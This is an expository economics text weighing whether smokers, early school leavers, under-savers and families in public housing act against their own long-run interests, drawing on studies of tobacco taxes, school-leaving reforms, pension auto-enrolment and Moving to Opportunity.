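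Another explanation is that the predictions rely on income, schooling and family circumstances, which affect happiness in other ways. Suppose one group has a 60 percent chance of smoking and another has a 20 percent chance, and better job prospects for people with little education raise the first group's wellbeing by 0.04 points in the year of a tax rise. The method divides 0.04 by 0.4, the difference in their chances of smoking, and attributes to the tax a gain of 0.1 points per smoker, two and a half times the unrelated change. The error can go in either direction, so it could exaggerate the benefit in America or the harm in Europe.

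A cigarette tax makes people smoke less and leaves them with less to spend. In 2005, the average pack in Odermatt and Stutzer's sample cost €3.45, when an hour's work at the minimum wage paid about €5. Research from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, found that people expected a higher cigarette tax to make them spend much less on clothing, health care and housing. Poorer smokers shifted their spending more.

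In the earlier example, $270 of each person's loss is tax. If the government returned that money as a fixed payment that did not depend on smoking, the office worker would gain $300 instead of $30. With β = 0.9, she would gain $90 instead of losing $180. Lower satisfaction after a tax rise is therefore compatible with present bias if the bias is mild or the tax is large.

The same point weakens the case for cue-triggered addiction. Bans take no money from smokers, so a mildly present-biased smoker could gain from a ban and lose from a tax even if cues played no part in her smoking. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to see what happens when smokers face a higher price and get the money back.

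Smokers pay the tax immediately, but most of the $35 of harm per pack would have come at the end of their lives. A 35-year-old who cuts down because of a tax may not notice the benefit until she is 70, and these studies mostly compare answers given within a few years of each tax change. An aware smoker might report some of the benefit early if she feels relieved about her future. But Benjamin and colleagues found that people give the future little weight when they rate their happiness or life satisfaction, so even a large expected gain might barely change their answers.

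Average satisfaction also leaves out length of life. If a tax allows someone to live to 80 instead of 72, and she is as satisfied in those eight years as before, her average satisfaction does not change, so a researcher has to count the extra years separately. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Tax Increases Benefit Lower-Income Smokers and Families* (2025) cites a study that did this with a model of 13 middle-income countries. The study projected that the poorest group would gain the most years of life from a 50 percent price rise. The campaign lobbies for such taxes, and the figures are projections, but they cover a benefit that none of the happiness studies could detect.

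### What cigarette purchases reveal

The happiness studies cannot be used to estimate β for smokers. If higher taxes had quickly and reliably made smokers happier, that would have been strong evidence against rational addiction, but only the early North American studies found anything like this. Later studies of Europe and the United States did not. The losses in those later studies don't establish that smokers are rational either, because the cost of the tax could explain them.

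Averages may also hide opposite effects on different smokers. Suppose a ban raises satisfaction by 0.07 points among the 30 percent of smokers who have tried and failed to quit, and lowers it by 0.03 points among the other 70 percent. The average effect is 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.

The case for correcting revealed preferences is strongest for would-be quitters. They planned to stop, tried, and went back to smoking, and two sets of data suggest that they are more satisfied when the law makes smoking harder. Their purchases probably overstate how much they want to smoke. Wellbeing reports give little reason to think this is true of smokers who have never tried to quit. Some of them may still be making a serious mistake, but the evidence would have to come from their health, how long they live, and what they knew about the risks when they started.

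## Leaving school at the earliest legal age

Pupils who leave school as soon as they legally can are able to start earning and stop attending lessons, but they may earn less for the rest of their working lives. Leaving without qualifications was one of the teenage mistakes that partly explained why children with little self-control in the Dunedin study did badly as adults. But if early leavers do earn less, the reason could be selection, meaning that the pupils who leave early would have earned less even if they had stayed.

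Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, avoided this problem by studying people whom the law had forced to stay in school. In *Do Dropouts Drop Out Too Soon?* (2002), he asks whether the benefits of the extra year outweighed its drawbacks for them. If they did, many of those who left under the old rules probably made a mistake.

### Born in March or in April

On 1 April 1947, Britain raised the minimum school-leaving age from 14 to 15. A child born in March 1933 could leave at 14, but one born that April had to stay until 15. The two grew up in the same country at the same time, and their parents could not have picked a birth month to suit a law passed years later. If people born just after the cut-off earn more at 50 than those born just before it, the extra schooling is the likely reason.

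Too few people are born in any one month to measure this precisely, so researchers use many years of births. Because younger generations tend to earn more anyway, they fit a smooth curve through earnings by date of birth and measure any jump at the cut-off. They then divide the jump by the average extra schooling, much as Levitt divided by the share of people whose decision his coin changed. The method fails if something else changed abruptly for children born in April 1933.

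The reform cut the share of 14-year-olds leaving school from about 57 percent in 1945 to less than 10 percent in 1948. Northern Ireland did not make the same change until 1957. Oreopoulos also used this delay to check whether people in Britain from the generations in between did better, relative to people in Northern Ireland, than earlier generations had.

Oreopoulos found that an extra compulsory year of school raised earnings or family income by 12 to 14 percent in three sets of surveys. It also made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to report poor health, 1.9 points less likely to be unemployed, and 5.4 percent more likely to be satisfied with life. In the published paper, *Do dropouts drop out too soon?* (2007), he estimates the gain in lifetime wealth at about 15 percent.

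### The price of one more year

By the earlier paper's estimates, a man who stayed in school until 16 instead of leaving at 15 gave up about £4,900 in wages, in 1998 pounds. In return, he could expect extra lifetime earnings worth £21,540 at age 15, discounted at 5 percent a year.

We can come close to that figure by supposing that the extra year adds £1,200 to his pay in each of the next 48 years, which is 12 percent of a £10,000 salary. At a discount rate r, the extra pay is worth:

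1,200 × [1 − (1 + r)^−48] / r

With r at 5 percent, this comes to about £21,700, so he gains 21,700 − 4,900 = £16,800 by staying. He would be right to leave only if another year of school were at least as bad for him as losing £16,800, which is more than he would earn in the best year of his career.

He might instead discount the future more heavily. The implied discount rate, at which the extra pay is worth exactly the £4,900 he gives up, is about 24 percent a year. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because young workers earn little and so gain little at first. At 24 percent, a 15-year-old would value a pound received at 35 at less than two pence. Oreopoulos cites O'Donoghue and Rabin's view that it seems wrong to weight wellbeing at 15 even five times as heavily as wellbeing at 35.

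Present bias is another possibility. Suppose the pupil can't borrow against his adult pay, so he benefits from the money only as it arrives. If he doesn't mind school at all, he will leave only if his β is below 4,900 / 21,700, or about 0.23, which is an extreme bias. A milder bias is enough if he also dislikes school. With β = 0.7, staying is worth this much to him at 15, before counting his dislike:

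0.7 × 21,700 − 4,900 = £10,290

If he dislikes the extra year of school as much as losing £12,000, he leaves. By the long-run criterion he should have stayed, because the net gain from staying is £21,700 − £4,900 − £12,000 = £4,800.

Oreopoulos thinks the real gain is larger. When he compared people in the same income bracket, the effect of schooling on life satisfaction fell by only about 40 percent. He attributes that 40 percent of the benefit to money and divides the financial gain of £21,540 by 0.4 to get a total of about £54,000. This step is unreliable because, as in the cohort studies, confounding and misreported incomes can distort the effect of income on satisfaction. He acknowledges that he would ideally need a separate source of variation in income.

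The published version concludes that dislike of school alone is unlikely to explain why people give up so much, and that the results fit better with teenagers ignoring or heavily discounting the future. This argument depends on the size of the gain from staying in school longer.

### Smaller gains in earnings

In *Forced to be Rich?*, Devereux and Hart (2009) could not reproduce the return of about 15 percent that Oreopoulos had estimated from the 1947 reform in a 2006 article, though they used the same household survey. They and Oreopoulos found problems in his computer code, and his published correction gives a return of 6 to 7 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. His calculation had also pooled men and women without adjusting for sex, and making that adjustment lowers the return to about 3 percent.

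The correction applied to the 2006 article, but the dropout paper used the same reform and much of the same survey data. Devereux and Hart also checked their result against payroll records, which covered about 1 percent of British workers from 1975 to 2001 and are more accurate than people's own reports. The reform raised men's earnings by about 1.5 percent and their schooling by about 0.4 years, which implies a return of about 4 percent for a full year of schooling (1.5 / 0.4). The household survey gave a return of 4 to 7 percent for men. They found no gain for women in either source.

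The table repeats the earlier calculation with these lower returns, keeping the £4,900 cost and, except in the last column, the 5 percent discount rate.

| Rise in earnings from one more year | Extra pay per year | Value at 15 | Dislike of school that would justify leaving | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | £1,200 | £21,700 | £16,800 | 24% |
| 7% | £700 | £12,700 | £7,800 | 14% |
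| 4% | £400 | £7,200 | £2,300 | 8% |
| 0% | £0 | £0 | None needed | None |

At 4 percent, a pupil who hates school and has no present bias could easily be right to leave. A present-biased pupil with β = 0.7 would value staying at only 0.7 × 7,200 − 4,900 = £140, so almost any dislike of school would make him leave. For women, the earnings data give no reason to think that leaving was a mistake. Devereux and Hart suggest that leaving early may have been rational.

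One possible reason for the low return is that the reform kept pupils in school only until 15, a year before the state exams. Devereux and Hart found no increase in the share of people with academic qualifications. Julien Grenet, whom they cite, found somewhat larger returns to the later rise from 15 to 16, which led more pupils to gain a qualification. A year that ends in an exam may be worth much more than one that doesn't, in which case we can learn little from the 1947 result about the effect of leaving a few months before graduation.

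### Health and length of life

If schooling made people much healthier, staying on could be worthwhile even without a large rise in pay. In *The Effect of Education on Adult Health and Mortality*, Clark and Royer (2010) studied the 1947 reform and the 1972 reform, which raised the leaving age to 16. They grouped people by month of birth, whereas Oreopoulos (2006) grouped them by year. This matters because people born from January to March 1933 fell under the old rule, and Clark and Royer found that comparing whole years could be quite misleading for some measures of health.

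They found no significant effect of the 1947 reform on deaths between the ages of 45 and 69. Their estimates rule out a reduction of more than 0.08 percentage points from a baseline of 18.4 percent. Since about half of the affected pupils stayed an extra year because of the law, the largest reduction per extra year consistent with the estimates is about 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16 points, or less than 1 percent of the deaths. Dorsett, Lui and Weale (2014), in *Education and its Effects on Income and Mortality of Men aged Sixty-five*, read the same results as showing slightly higher mortality, if anything.

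The evidence from the 1972 reform is much weaker. It covers deaths between ages 20 and 44, which are rare (2.4 percent), and rules out only reductions of more than 0.34 percentage points. The reform kept about a quarter of pupils in school longer, so the data would still fit a reduction of up to 0.34 / 0.25, or about 1.4 points, per extra year, which is more than half of all deaths at those ages.

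Clark and Royer also found small effects at best on blood pressure, weight, smoking, drinking and people's ratings of their own health. This conflicts with the health gains Oreopoulos reported. The published version, *The Effect of Education on Adult Mortality and Health* (Clark and Royer, 2013), still concludes that the reforms raised schooling and wages without affecting health.

None of these studies re-examined the gain in life satisfaction, which was estimated by comparing Britain with Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Devereux and Hart distrust such comparisons for earnings because British and Northern Irish earnings often diverged even when no law had changed. The same could be true of satisfaction, and three places are too few to show how much the differences in satisfaction between them normally vary.

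### Why the American results are fragile

American states changed their schooling laws at different times in the early twentieth century. Adriana Lleras-Muney used these changes to estimate that an extra year of school cut the chance of dying within ten years by 3 to 4 percentage points, from a baseline of about 10 percent. But schooling was already rising and mortality already falling, and Clark and Royer cite work by Bhashkar Mazumder showing that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers model those trends.

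A small error in the trend can cause a large error in the result because the American laws affected only about 5 percent of pupils. Suppose that better sanitation lowers mortality by an extra 0.1 points in the states that tighten their laws. A researcher who assumes that all states share one trend will attribute this decline to schooling and divide it by 0.05, the average number of extra years of schooling per person. The estimated effect is then a fall of 2 points per extra year, even if schooling has no effect on mortality. The same error after the 1947 reform, when the divisor is about 0.5, would produce an effect of only 0.2 points.

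Melvin Stephens and Dou-Yan Yang found in 2014 that American estimates of schooling's effects on wages, unemployment and divorce have the same weakness. Many became insignificant or changed sign when the two researchers allowed differences between generations to vary by region. Schooling may still have had benefits in America, but researchers can't use these laws to measure them without a good account of what else was changing.

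Galama, Lleras-Muney and van Kippersluis later reviewed trials, twin studies and natural experiments in *The Effect of Education on Health and Mortality*. They describe education's effect on health as widely debated and find no convincing evidence that education reduces obesity. Even the positive results may be out of date. *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?* notes that past studies found gains for would-be dropouts only under laws from many decades ago.

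### Four reasons to leave

Present bias, ignorance of the returns, lack of money and dislike of school could each lead the same pupil to leave. Long-run outcomes help most with assessing dislike, because we can use them to estimate how strong it would have to be to explain the decision. A dislike equivalent to £16,800 is hard to believe for half the country's pupils, but £2,300 is plausible. The outcomes still don't measure the dislike itself, since a survey of 50-year-olds doesn't record how miserable they were in class at 14.

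Oreopoulos used a 1990 survey of European youth to look for signs that school made early leavers miserable. More than 90 percent of British 15-year-olds who planned to leave at 16 were satisfied with life, compared with 80 percent of 16-year-olds who had already left. If school were making them miserable, we would expect the opposite. But the two groups were made up of different people, and some of the leavers may have been unhappy because they could not find work. Asked why they had left, over half of the 16- to 25-year-olds who had done so as soon as they could said they disliked school or saw no point in continuing.

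Only 12.6 percent of them said they needed money, and 37 percent of leavers reported financial difficulty, against 26 percent of those still waiting to leave. This is some evidence against lack of money as the main reason in 1990, but weaker evidence about families in 1947. Outcomes alone can't settle the matter, because a pupil who leaves to help pay the rent may earn less at 40 and still have made the best choice available to him.

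As with the office worker's pizza, outcome data can't show whether a pupil left school because of present bias or ignorance of the benefits of staying. A pupil could see "no point" in another year for either reason. Ignorance may not have been the pupil's mistake, since nobody leaving school in 1947 could have known what wages would be in 1990.

Hindsight judgements also can't separate impatience from a lack of information. *Staying in School*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a study in which 74 percent of dropouts said they would have stayed if they could choose again. They may regret their impatience, or they may have learned something about the job market that they couldn't have known at the time.

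Oreopoulos discusses two further possibilities. Parents may bear the cost of another year while their children get the benefit. Or a pupil may leave because all his friends do. In that case, a law that keeps the whole group in school could help him when a scholarship for him alone would not. Oreopoulos and Salvanes add that schooling may make people more patient and better at making decisions, so early leavers may lack the skills they needed to decide well.

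Researchers would have to change the conditions under which pupils choose to separate the explanations. Information about earnings should keep misinformed pupils in school, and a grant should keep those who need money. A binding decision made a year in advance should keep more of those who are present-biased.

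## Retirement saving and regret in later life

Present bias could keep someone from saving for her whole career. Suppose that paying into a pension this year would cost the office worker 8 in spending that she would have enjoyed, and bring her 10 in retirement. With β = 0.7, saving is worth this much to her today:

Saving this year: 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1

Saving next year: 0.7 × (10 − 8) = +1.4

A worker who spends her money now and plans to start saving next year will face the same choice then. Economists who want governments to push people into saving often assume that many workers do this and will wish at 70 that they had saved more.

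But people reach retirement with little money for other reasons. A colleague on a lower wage might fall behind on his rent if he saved, losing 11 to gain 10, so he is right not to save. Another wants to spend her money on travel while her knees are still good. A third saved for years, lost his job at 55 and lived on his savings. Economists also disagree about whether people save too little. *Saving Regret* (Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that 80 percent of American households save at least as much as a standard model of lifetime saving predicts. It also cites claims that older generations in Germany, Italy and Japan saved too much, given their generous public pensions.

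### Asking people whether they would save more

Börsch-Supan and colleagues surveyed about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 in 2016. They asked respondents to think back to when they were about 45 and say whether they would save more, less or about the same if they could redo their spending and saving since then.

People can wish they had saved more without thinking about what they would have given up, so the researchers tried to make them consider it. For a randomly chosen group, the answer option was worded "spend less and save more", which lowered the share who picked it from 67 to 61 percent. Those who picked either version then had to say what they would have cut. Men most often named cars and holidays, and women named clothes and holidays. People who couldn't have cut anything could withdraw their answer. After that, 58.5 percent still wished they had saved more, and only 1.7 percent wished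 they had saved less.

Respondents seem to have meant their answers. Among the poorest quarter, 72 percent expressed regret, compared with 39 percent of the richest quarter. When the researchers repeated the question about eighteen months later, 77 percent of those who took both surveys gave the same answer, and about two-thirds of those with regrets felt them strongly or very strongly.

If present bias were the main cause of regret, procrastinators should have more regrets. The survey asked people how often they put things off, gave up before starting or left tasks unfinished, but most of these answers had no consistent relationship with regret. All the personality questions together explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in regret, while financial surprises explained much more.

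| What people reported | Share who wished they had saved more |
|---|---|
| Health problem that limited work | 79% |
| Unemployment | 77% |
| Large health expenses | 68% |
| All respondents | 59% |
| Higher earnings than expected | 53% |
| Inheritance | 46% |
| Better investments than expected | 36% |

The published version, *Saving regret and procrastination* (2023), again reports only weak evidence that saving regret is linked to procrastination. Börsch-Supan, Hurd and Rohwedder (2020) found that regret was more common in the United States than in Singapore because more Americans had suffered shocks such as job loss or the end of a marriage.

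These results don't rule out present bias, partly because of how the survey measured shocks. It counted only surprises that left people's finances worse than they had expected. Someone with plenty of savings could lose her job for six months and have no shock to report, while someone who had put off saving would be hurt more by the same job loss and be more likely to report it. The procrastination questions were also imprecise. When asked how often they put off things they should do, 77 percent of people chose "some time", so their answers showed little about who procrastinated more.

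Bank records suggest a larger role for present bias. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, studied customers of a large British financial institution, some of whom kept paying into a pension while carrying credit card debt. Choukhmane and Palmer's model could explain doing this briefly without present bias, but not for six years. They estimate that roughly half of the customers are present-biased and don't realise it. The estimate depends on the model being right about people's other reasons for holding debt, but it is based on what people did with their money rather than how they described themselves.

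### A bad decision or a bad outcome

Two households have the same income and make the same plan at 45, which is not to save anything extra. Extra saving would have cost each of them 5 in lost spending. It would bring 3 in retirement if they stay healthy, or 11 if illness forces them to stop work early. If the chance of illness is 20 percent, extra saving is worth this much on average:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 11 − 5 = −0.4

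Both households are right not to save more. Then someone in one household falls ill. That household would have been 11 − 5 = 6 better off with the extra savings, and it tells the survey that it should have saved more. The healthy household would have been 2 worse off with the extra savings and has no regrets. The two households made the same decision with the same information, so the difference in regret is due to luck.

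Hindsight can also make a bad plan look good. If the chance of illness was 40 percent and neither household checked, extra saving was worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 11 − 5 = +1.2, so the plan to forgo it was a mistake. Yet 60 percent of households that follow the plan will stay healthy and be content. In both cases, the share of households with regrets is the share who fall ill.

Researchers could better judge a savings plan by asking everyone who followed it how much better or worse off they would have been with more savings. If the 20% who fell ill would each have gained 6 units and the other 80% would each have lost 2, the average is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. This is the expected value of extra saving before anyone knew who would fall ill. A yes-or-no question about regret would miss these amounts. Even the average would mislead after a deep recession, when the whole group may have been unlucky.

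Börsch-Supan and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational person would not regret a sound plan that turned out badly, but they doubt that many people are so rational. They also acknowledge that shocks may be linked to regret because people judged the risks correctly but were unlucky, because they underestimated the risks, or because the risks grew after they made their plans. Even among people who said they had more than enough money for their future needs, 31 percent wished they had saved more.

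As with early school leavers, the remedy for saving too little depends on the cause. Insurance against unemployment or disability would help people who were unlucky. If people put off saving, their employers could enroll them in a retirement plan automatically.

### Automatic enrolment after the first year

Under automatic enrolment, an employer pays part of each worker's salary into a pension unless the worker opts out. In early results from the four companies mentioned earlier, enrolment at least doubled. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 percent to their contributions. The paper attributes the default's effect largely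 to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

Automatic enrolment may raise participation in the first year without adding much to savings at 65. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 American pension plans and a representative survey of British workers. He found that automatic enrolment raised contributions at 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months. Workers who had to sign up often did so later, and then raised their contributions faster than those whose employers had enrolled them. After being automatically enrolled at one job, workers were also less likely to join the next employer's pension if they had to sign up for it.

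Automatic enrolment is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect over a whole career, so Choukhmane used a model to project it. The model predicts a negligible effect on wealth in the long run, except among the lowest earners.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, also accounted for what happens when workers leave. They studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each employee, they worked out how much would remain after the employee left the job, and converted it into the steady share of salary that would have produced the same amount.

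A reader of the early studies who extrapolated from the first year would estimate an average gain of 2.6 percent of income a year. The full calculation gives 0.6 percent. On a salary of $40,000, the gain is $240 a year instead of $1,040. With the 5 percent return that the researchers assume, these annual gains would grow over 40 years to about $29,000 instead of about $126,000.

Part of the difference arose because other workers caught up. Many employees also refused the yearly increases. In a wider group of 21 companies, only 43 percent accepted the first one and 29 percent the third. Others left before they had worked long enough to keep their employer's contributions. Employees who left a company withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts as cash.

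Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. But *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, points to a similar figure. Eight years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised balances, net of withdrawals, by 4 to 5 percent of one year's pay, or a little over half a percent of pay per year.

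Choi and colleagues describe a model in which present bias explains both the saving and the withdrawals. The office worker stays in the pension because she puts off the effort of leaving it, and when she changes jobs she takes the cash because she can spend it now. Locking the money away until retirement would prevent that withdrawal, but it would also prevent one by a colleague who has lost his job and needs the money for rent. The regret surveys suggest that many people have been in his position.

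### Money from elsewhere

A larger pension makes someone richer only if she doesn't offset it by borrowing more or saving less elsewhere. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) tests for extra borrowing in Britain, where automatic enrolment was introduced among about 160,000 small employers in a random order. Each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to an average worker's pension and £7 to debts such as overdrafts and personal loans. Over the study's 41 months, that comes to roughly £1,350 to £1,600 of pension savings and £290 of debt. Mortgage debt rose by far more, about £120 a month, but the effect on people's wealth is hard to judge without knowing the value of the homes they bought. Enrolment also made people slightly less likely to default on loans, so there is little sign that the borrowing got them into trouble.

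*Borrowing to Save?*, by Beshears, Skimmyhorn and colleagues (2022), found that when the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian staff in a retirement savings plan, their debt excluding car loans and first mortgages did not rise significantly. After four years, these employees had contributed an extra 4.1 percent of a year's salary.

Choukhmane and Palmer also had data on people's spending. In 2018 and 2019, Britain raised the minimum pension contribution in two steps from 2 to 8 percent of salary, including the employer's share. For every £1 workers lost in take-home pay, they cut spending by 34p, mostly on things like restaurants and leisure. The other 66p came from running down bank balances or borrowing more on credit cards. People with little in the bank cut their spending the most, while those with plenty of savings mainly moved money from one account to another. The results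 cover only about two years, and people can't run down their bank balances indefinitely.

Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do State “Auto-IRA” Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?*, studied Oregon, which in 2017 began requiring employers without a pension plan to enrol workers in individual retirement accounts. Compared with similar workers in states that did not yet require this, Oregon's workers became 2.7 percentage points more likely to have such an account. Their average balance rose by $8,642 and their credit card debt by $90.

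The rise in balances is hard to believe, though the result would be excellent if it were accurate. If the whole increase belonged to the new account holders, each would have about $320,000 (8,642 / 0.027), which nobody could save through small payroll deductions by 2022, when the data end. People who already had accounts may have gained too, but something other than the policy probably explains much of the increase. The $90 of extra debt is more plausible, though it is small compared with the normal differences between households. The researchers did not estimate the effect on long-run wealth.

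### Three ways to judge a default

If a pension default is judged by final wealth, every extra pound saved counts as a gain, even if the worker needed the money more at 30. A judgment based on regret depends on who later fell ill. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) instead judge defaults in American workplace pensions by workers' own choices.

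A simplified example shows how this can work. Choukhmane estimates that people act as if leaving the default cost them about $250 in time and trouble. Suppose a company with 100 workers starts enrolling them automatically. Forty would have joined anyway, and each now saves $250 of trouble. Ten opt out, and each loses $250. The other 50 stay wherever the company puts them, so being in the pension must be worth somewhere between −$250 and +$250 to each of them. The total gain is:

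40 × 250 − 10 × 250 ± 50 × 250 = $7,500 ± $12,500

The new default could therefore cause anything from a $5,000 loss to a $20,000 gain. The 40 workers who would have joined anyway count as better off, although their final wealth may be no different. A worker who opts out to pay her rent counts as worse off only because of the paperwork, even if at 70 she regrets opting out.

The range depends on the $250 being a real cost. The office worker might stay out of a pension worth thousands of dollars to her because she puts off a ten-minute form every week. We could then infer almost nothing about the pension's value to her from her failure to sign up, or from her failure to opt out if she were enrolled automatically. Someone has to decide which of her choices to count as evidence of her preferences. Choukhmane concludes that automatic enrolment improves welfare only if the policymaker is willing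 to overrule people's impatience or cares strongly about redistribution.

Choukhmane and Palmer show how much a saver gains if the policymaker does overrule present bias. Suppose the office worker is indifferent between spending another £1 and putting it in her pension. With β = 0.7, the pension money is worth 1/0.7, or about £1.43, by the long-run criterion, so she gains 43p for each pound of spending she gives up. If she cuts her spending by only 34p for each pound of lost pay, she gains 0.34 × 43p, or about 15p, leaving aside taxes and her employer's contribution. She gains nothing if she takes the whole pound from her savings account, and a colleague with no present bias gains nothing wherever he finds the money.

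A policy therefore does the most good when it reaches present-biased people who will cut their spending. In Choukhmane and Palmer's model, neither automatic enrolment alone nor doubling employers' matching contributions does much good, because the workers who respond are mostly patient people with savings to move. Britain's combination of automatic enrolment and higher minimum contributions does better, and is worth as much as 0.5 percent more spending in retirement, or 1.4 percent for present-biased workers. Raising the state's guaranteed retirement income by £650 a year is worth 1.7 percent. This income insures people against living longer than they expected, and present-biased pensioners can't spend it all in the first few years.

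## Housing vouchers and job training whose effects appear years later

Automatic enrolment raised pension contributions a great deal after one year but much less after three. A long follow-up can also reveal a benefit that does not appear at first. In one American housing experiment, researchers found no gain in earnings for more than a decade, then found a large one among people who had been young children when their families moved.

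### Leaving public housing by lottery

Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department enrolled 4,604 families in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. The families lived in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and all had applied to move. A lottery put them into three groups. The first received vouchers to help rent private homes, but only in districts where fewer than 10 percent of residents were poor. The second received ordinary vouchers without that restriction, and the third received nothing from the experiment.

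Only 48 percent of the families with restricted vouchers and 63 percent of those with ordinary vouchers used them to move. Someone who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that the rest preferred to stay, although they had signed up to leave.

*Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig et al., 2012) compared everyone who won a voucher in the lottery with everyone who entered and lost, whether or not they moved, which prevents selection bias. A year after the lottery, the average winner lived in a district where 34 percent of residents were poor, compared with 50 percent for the control group. This gap of 16 percentage points shrank to 9 after five years and 3 after 10 to 15 years, mostly because control families also moved to less poor districts.

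Congress hoped the experiment would raise adults' earnings. Researchers detected no such effect after about five years or after 10 to 15 years. Robert Ellickson, a law professor who generally favours vouchers, concluded that the case for breaking up poor neighbourhoods was "hardly so plain".

But few of the parents had applied in order to earn more. About three-quarters listed getting away from gangs and drugs among their top two reasons, about half listed better schools, and only 6 or 7 percent listed a job. Earnings were therefore a poor test of whether moving had given them what they wanted.

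In the later interviews, interviewers also asked people how happy they were, offering the same three answers as the American survey in the smoking research. Winning a voucher raised happiness by about 0.1 standard deviations. Since only about half of the winners used their vouchers, the gain for those who did was about twice as large, assuming the vouchers had no effect on the others. Mental health seemed to improve slightly. A broad index of physical health showed no clear change, though the same team had earlier found lower rates of extreme obesity and diabetes.

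Ludwig and his co-authors calculate that living in a district with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised happiness by as much as an extra $13,000 a year would. The control group's average income was about $20,000. The gain in happiness is more reliable than its dollar value, because the dollar value depends on the estimated effect of income on happiness. If the true effect were twice as large, the dollar value would halve.

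Researchers did not ask about happiness in the five-year survey, so we can't tell whether it rose in the first year or the tenth. They changed their conclusion about the adults because they measured a different outcome, and they might have done so much sooner if they had asked about happiness earlier.

### What waiting revealed about the children

In *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues found no detectable effect on young people's schooling 10 to 15 years after the lottery. On some other measures, girls did better and boys did worse. It was still too early to measure the younger children's adult earnings, since a child who moved at age 4 in 1996 was only 16 in 2008.

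*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who had moved to a less poor area before the age of 13 earned more, were more likely to go to college and were less likely to become single parents. Chetty and colleagues estimate that those who moved with a restricted voucher had incomes $3,477 higher in their mid-twenties, 31 percent above the control group's average of $11,270. Children who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than they would have otherwise, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

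The gains were smaller for children who moved at older ages, which suggests that each additional year of childhood in a better area helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there before age 18 adds $500 to a child's annual income as an adult, while the disruption of moving subtracts $2,500 from it.

Moved at 4: 14 × 500 − 2,500 = +$4,500

Moved at 13: 5 × 500 − 2,500 = $0

Moved at 16: 2 × 500 − 2,500 = −$1,500

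If all the families move in the same year, researchers who study 26-year-olds ten years later will see only people who moved at 16, and the policy will seem to have cost each of them $1,500 a year. The 26-year-olds they study twelve years after that will have moved at 4 and gained $4,500. Both results are correct for the people studied, but a government that acted on the first alone would abandon a policy that helps young children.

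Families who volunteer to move might have children who are unusually likely to benefit. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) studied children whose families had to leave public housing because the authorities were demolishing it. The results suggest that children can benefit from a better neighbourhood even if their parents did not volunteer to move.

### When the parent chooses for the child

People who smoke or save for retirement bear most of the consequences themselves. In the housing experiment, parents decided whether to move, and the children of those who moved earned more twenty years later. Those earnings are evidence of what was good for the children, but they can't by themselves show that a parent who stayed had misjudged what she wanted.

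Suppose that moving costs a mother 10 now, because she will lose the neighbours who look after her daughter, and brings the daughter a benefit of 30 as an adult. The mother counts her daughter's benefit at 40 percent of its full value and has β = 0.7, so moving is worth this much to her:

0.7 × 0.4 × 30 − 10 = −1.6

The mother stays, although by the long-run criterion she should have moved (0.4 × 30 − 10 = +2). A neighbour with the same cost and benefit has no present bias but counts her own daughter's benefit at only 30 percent, so she also stays (0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1).

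Both daughters lose 30, but only the first mother has made a mistake by her own standards. If we say the neighbour should have moved, we are giving her daughter's interests more weight than she did. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what parents owe their children rather than a correction of her preferences.

Most parents probably care more than these two do, judging by how heavily they weighted their children's health in the survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues. A parent who cares that much and still stays may not know what moving would do for her child, and in 1996 nobody knew. Even a parent who had known could have faced a hard choice if she had a 4-year-old and a 16-year-old.

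### Families who would have moved with help

Parents may also have wanted to move but failed to find a flat. Families might live in poor areas because they prefer to be near relatives and work, or because they lack information and face obstacles to leaving. Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, among Seattle families who had received housing vouchers.

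The researchers randomly offered some families information, money and personal help to find housing in areas with high upward mobility, where children from poor families tend to earn more as adults. In his lecture slides on the trial, Chetty lists counselling, introductions to landlords and short-term financial assistance. The share of families who moved to such areas rose from 15 to 53 percent.

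A second trial showed that the personal search help accounted for most of this increase. In interviews, families said the help left them with less to deal with at once and addressed their particular needs. Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families have no strong preference for staying in areas that offer their children few opportunities.

The help led about 38 more of every 100 families to choose a high-mobility area. For these families, the old addresses reflected the difficulty of searching more than any wish to stay, but without the trial, an observer would have taken them as evidence of a preference for other areas. We can't assume that the 47 who still lived elsewhere wanted to, since they may have faced obstacles that the help did not remove.

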